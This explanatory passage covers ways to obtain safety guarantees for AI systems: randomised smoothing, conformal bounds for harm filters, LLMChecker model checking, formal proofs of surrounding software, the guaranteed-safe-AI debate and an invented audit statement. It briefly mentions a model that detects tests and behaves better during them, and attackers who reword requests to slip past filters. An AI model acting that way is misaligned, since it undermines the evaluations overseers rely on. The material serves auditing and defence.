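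Sometimes the system itself causes the change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A model might also detect a test and behave better during it, and then even prompts from the right source would give misleading results. Repeating the test on fresh traffic helps with gradual changes, but not with a model that detects tests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, uses a proof based on Gödel's logic to argue for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

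### Adding noise to the input

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee that holds against an adversary who makes only small changes to the input. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. After a small change to the input, the distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps with the old one, so no label's share can change much.

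Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top label has a probability p above one half, the smoothed label can't change within this distance of the input:

```
R  =  σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If all of 3,000 noisy copies get the same label, then p is at least about 0.999 at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as before. With σ = 0.25, the distance is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77. Spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of this size would move every value by about 3.5/255.

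Randomized smoothing only needs to run the classifier, so it avoids the loose bounds that limit verifiers on deep networks. However, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so deployers must run the original classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each input and accept some loss of accuracy from the noise.

For text, noise can be added by hiding words. Suppose a filter labels requests as harmful or harmless, and each noisy copy of a request hides each word independently with a probability of 90%. If an attacker replaces five words, a copy of the altered request differs from the matching copy of the original only if at least one replaced word is visible, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. So if 95% of the original's copies are labeled "harmful", at least 54% of the altered request's copies are too, and the smoothed label stays the same. With six replaced words,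 the proof fails because the guaranteed share drops to 48%, which is less than half.

This is a guarantee about real text, which few of the methods for transformers can offer. But the filter has to judge each request from about a tenth of its words, which would hardly be enough for a chatbot to write useful replies. An attacker can also rewrite the whole request.

### Conformal methods

*Conformal methods* turn a score into a guarantee about future examples. Suppose a filter gives each reply a danger score, and an auditor has collected 999 dangerous replies. The auditor sorts their scores and sets the alarm threshold at the 50th lowest. If the next dangerous reply comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it is in one of the lowest 50 places, so the filter misses it with probability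 at most 5%.

The argument works for any filter, even a poor one, though a poor filter will flag many harmless replies. The 5% is an average over all dangerous replies from that source. If 5% of them concern explosives, the filter could miss every one of those and still meet the guarantee. An attacker who searches for wordings with low scores is not drawing from the same source, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

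### Checking the most likely replies

Sampling can miss a reply that has a probability of one in a thousand. An alternative is to take one prompt, list the model's most likely replies up to a fixed length, and calculate the exact probability of each. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with a tool called LLMChecker.

The tool builds a tree whose root is the prompt. At each step it adds the most likely next tokens until their probabilities sum to a threshold α, or until it has added k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state that it doesn't explore. A user-supplied function scores every text in the tree, for example by counting words associated with men and women. A *model checker*, a program that explores all the states of a system, then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

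Suppose a model continues a prompt with "he" 50% of the time, "the" 30% of the time and other tokens otherwise. With α = 0.8, the tool keeps the first two. If "the" leads to "he" 10% of the time, and another 20% of what follows "the" goes to the end state, the result for "he" within two tokens is:

```
found        0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1  =  0.53
unchecked    0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2  =  0.26
```

The true probability therefore lies between 53% and 79%. LLMChecker reports the lower bound. The table shows some of its results, for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

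| Prompt | Text to find | Model | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Leans male, within 5 tokens | Mistral-7B | 3.65% |
| "The player won because" | Leans female, within 5 tokens | Mistral-7B | 0.30% |
| "The player won because" | Leans male, within 5 tokens | Llama 2 7B | 0.03% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Close match to the novel after 5 tokens | Gemma-7B | 33% |
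| "Lolita, light of my life," | Close match to the novel after 5 tokens | Gemma-2B | 6% |
| "The exam was" | Clearly positive, within 4 tokens | Gemma-7B | 10% |

Each of these figures is a lower limit on the true probability, so they are good evidence that the models can produce such text but much weaker evidence that a model avoids it. The gender queries used α = 0.8, so even if the limit of 15 tokens per step never applied, the tree might contain only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the total probability. A result of zero would then leave up to 67% unchecked. An auditor who uses the tool should report the unchecked share with every result.

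A larger tree reduces the unchecked share but takes longer to build. The first Mistral query produced 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours. In a test with two-token replies, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states for Gemma-2B from 499 to 9,637, and the probability of male-leaning text from 0.4% to 0.5%. The longest replies in any test had ten tokens, with only three options at each step.

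Each result also covers only one prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" gave a noticeably higher probability of male-leaning text than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock". The method suits narrow questions with short answers, such as whether a model that must answer "approve" or "refuse" gives the wrong word a higher probability in any of a list of important cases.

### Proofs about the surrounding software

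A deployed model depends on ordinary programs that read files, check permissions and run the commands it issues. Auditors can prove properties of this code that they can't prove of the model, and AI systems have recently made such proofs much easier to produce.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the formal-methods company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs concern ordinary compiled code. They prove nothing about the weights of Claude or any other model. (The team includes Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who earlier worked on the compact proofs for small transformers.)

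The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running open-source code on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library already had test programs for this purpose, and the team converted them into specifications that cover every input up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

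The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that a binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Trying to prove the libraries safe also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML-parsing library libexpat.

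Rocq can't check whether the specification and the model of the computer are right. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) approves of proving properties of compiled code, because it removes the need to trust a compiler. But readers still have to trust the mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. He recommends dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and always naming the proved properties.

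jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a tester who used Claude to attack a program that had proofs in Lean. The tester found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs, but did find two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

As with Astrée, nobody had to work out what counts as an error, because the test programs already defined it. The proofs matter to an audit of a frontier model mainly where the safety argument depends on other software, such as a sandbox that should keep the model's commands from reaching the network. Even there, proving that the sandbox does not crash would not prove that it lets nothing out, and someone would have to specify that stronger property.

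### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, a co-author of Reluplex, want much stronger guarantees than these. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

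Proponents of formal verification for AI safety compare the present state of AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of the programme, also compares it with structural engineering but argues that it goes far beyond what engineers do. Engineers model physical forces to estimate tolerances, whereas the programme adds a formal definition of safety and hopes for very strong proofs about it. The analogy is also weak because an AI system may face people who search for inputs that make it fail, and ordinary bridge traffic involves no such search.

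A verifier for a single network can prove only how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. Whether a reply harms someone also depends on what people do with it, so a proof about harm needs a description of the world, called a world model. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For open-ended systems, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI help write causal models, which human experts would then audit.

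One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One response is that the model can include uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound is correct, but a strong guarantee requires a very small ε when n is large. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires justifying an ε of about 0.00001.

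People are especially hard to model. The proposal is to define a set of possible behaviours for each person and prove that the property holds for every behaviour in the set, which is a form of over-approximation. Like loose bounds on a network, a set that is too broad can prevent a proof even when the property is true. For example, if the recipient of an email may do anything at all, no verifier can prove that sending it is harmless.

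Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This does not seem to follow, because such an AI needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a guarantee needs a model good enough for everything the AI might do. An auditor might also be unable to read the AI's own model. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets others examine those assumptions.

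Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that specifying it formally would need a detailed world model. They also warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal use can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it, so a specification may have to be very accurate to remain reliable. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve this, since even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences.

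Formal verification practitioners share the concern. Galois, a company that sells formal methods, published a 2025 essay titled *Specifications Don't Exist*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications and models. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because engineers can define what a correct engine does but have no formula for a correct seat. Most of what a chatbot writes is closer to the seat, since no formula defines when it is correct.

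One reply is to specify the whole system instead of the AI inside it. "The car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to state given a model of the street, whereas nobody can define correct recognition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Another is to begin with tasks that have simple specifications, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Both are good answers for machines whose physical effects can be described in advance, but they help less with a general assistant, whose effects depend on what its readers learn from it.

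Supporters of formal verification also object to requiring that a proof fit whatever system developers build. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of them argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified. That would rule out designs whose safety can't be verified, which currently include every frontier model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. A standard set of tests is at Level 2, and automated attacks are at Level 4. They think strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the state space it has not covered. Proved upper limits on the probability of failure start at Level 9.

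Verifiers have so far been unable to handle large transformers, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. The verifier can check each output, such as a program the AI has written, without analysing the AI itself. Or developers can extract what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify that code. Dalrymple and colleagues also predicted that AI would take over most of the work of writing proofs.

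The proofs for the 123 libraries support that prediction for ordinary code. They are much weaker evidence for the programme as a whole, because the specifications came from existing tests and the "world" consisted of a processor and an operating system. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* from ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked in 2024, concentrates on guarantees for things AI produces, such as code, chip designs and control systems. The approach has the best prospects there, though the thesis also includes scientific models and decision support, which are harder to specify.

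Some supporters treat a proof as only one layer of defence among several, since an attacker can still exploit anything that the specification or the world model leaves out. On this view, a narrow proof is worth having even if nobody ever proves that a frontier model is safe.

### A specimen audit statement

Developers increasingly present evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For formal evidence, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for sound proofs, qualified tools, a close match between the verified model and the real system, and a clear record of assumptions and coverage. Statistical evidence needs the same care, especially in choosing inputs. A random sample of all traffic would contain hardly any requests about toxic chemicals, so finding no failures in it would provide little evidence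 about how the model handles them.

The following statement makes one claim about a model and another about the software around it. All the details are invented.

| Item | Claim about the model | Claim about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Example-5, weights of 20 November 2026, system prompt 14, temperature 1 | Parser for uploaded files, compiled build 412 |
| Property | The reply contains no method for making any of 50 listed toxic substances | The parser exits without a crash or memory error |
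| Input set | Single requests in English about chemistry, as users sent them from 1 to 14 November 2026 | Every file under 64 MB |
| Method | Auditors drew 3,000 requests independently at random and generated one reply to each. Two chemists read every reply. | An AI system wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it |
| Result | No violations. At 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of such requests lead to one. | Proved for the whole input set |
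| Assumptions | The chemists missed no violation, and the model behaves the same in tests as in use | The descriptions of the processor and operating system are accurate, and Rocq has no relevant bug |
| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, other languages, longer conversations, use of tools, substances not on the list, later traffic and later versions | Whether the parser reads files correctly, other software, hardware faults, and anything the model writes |
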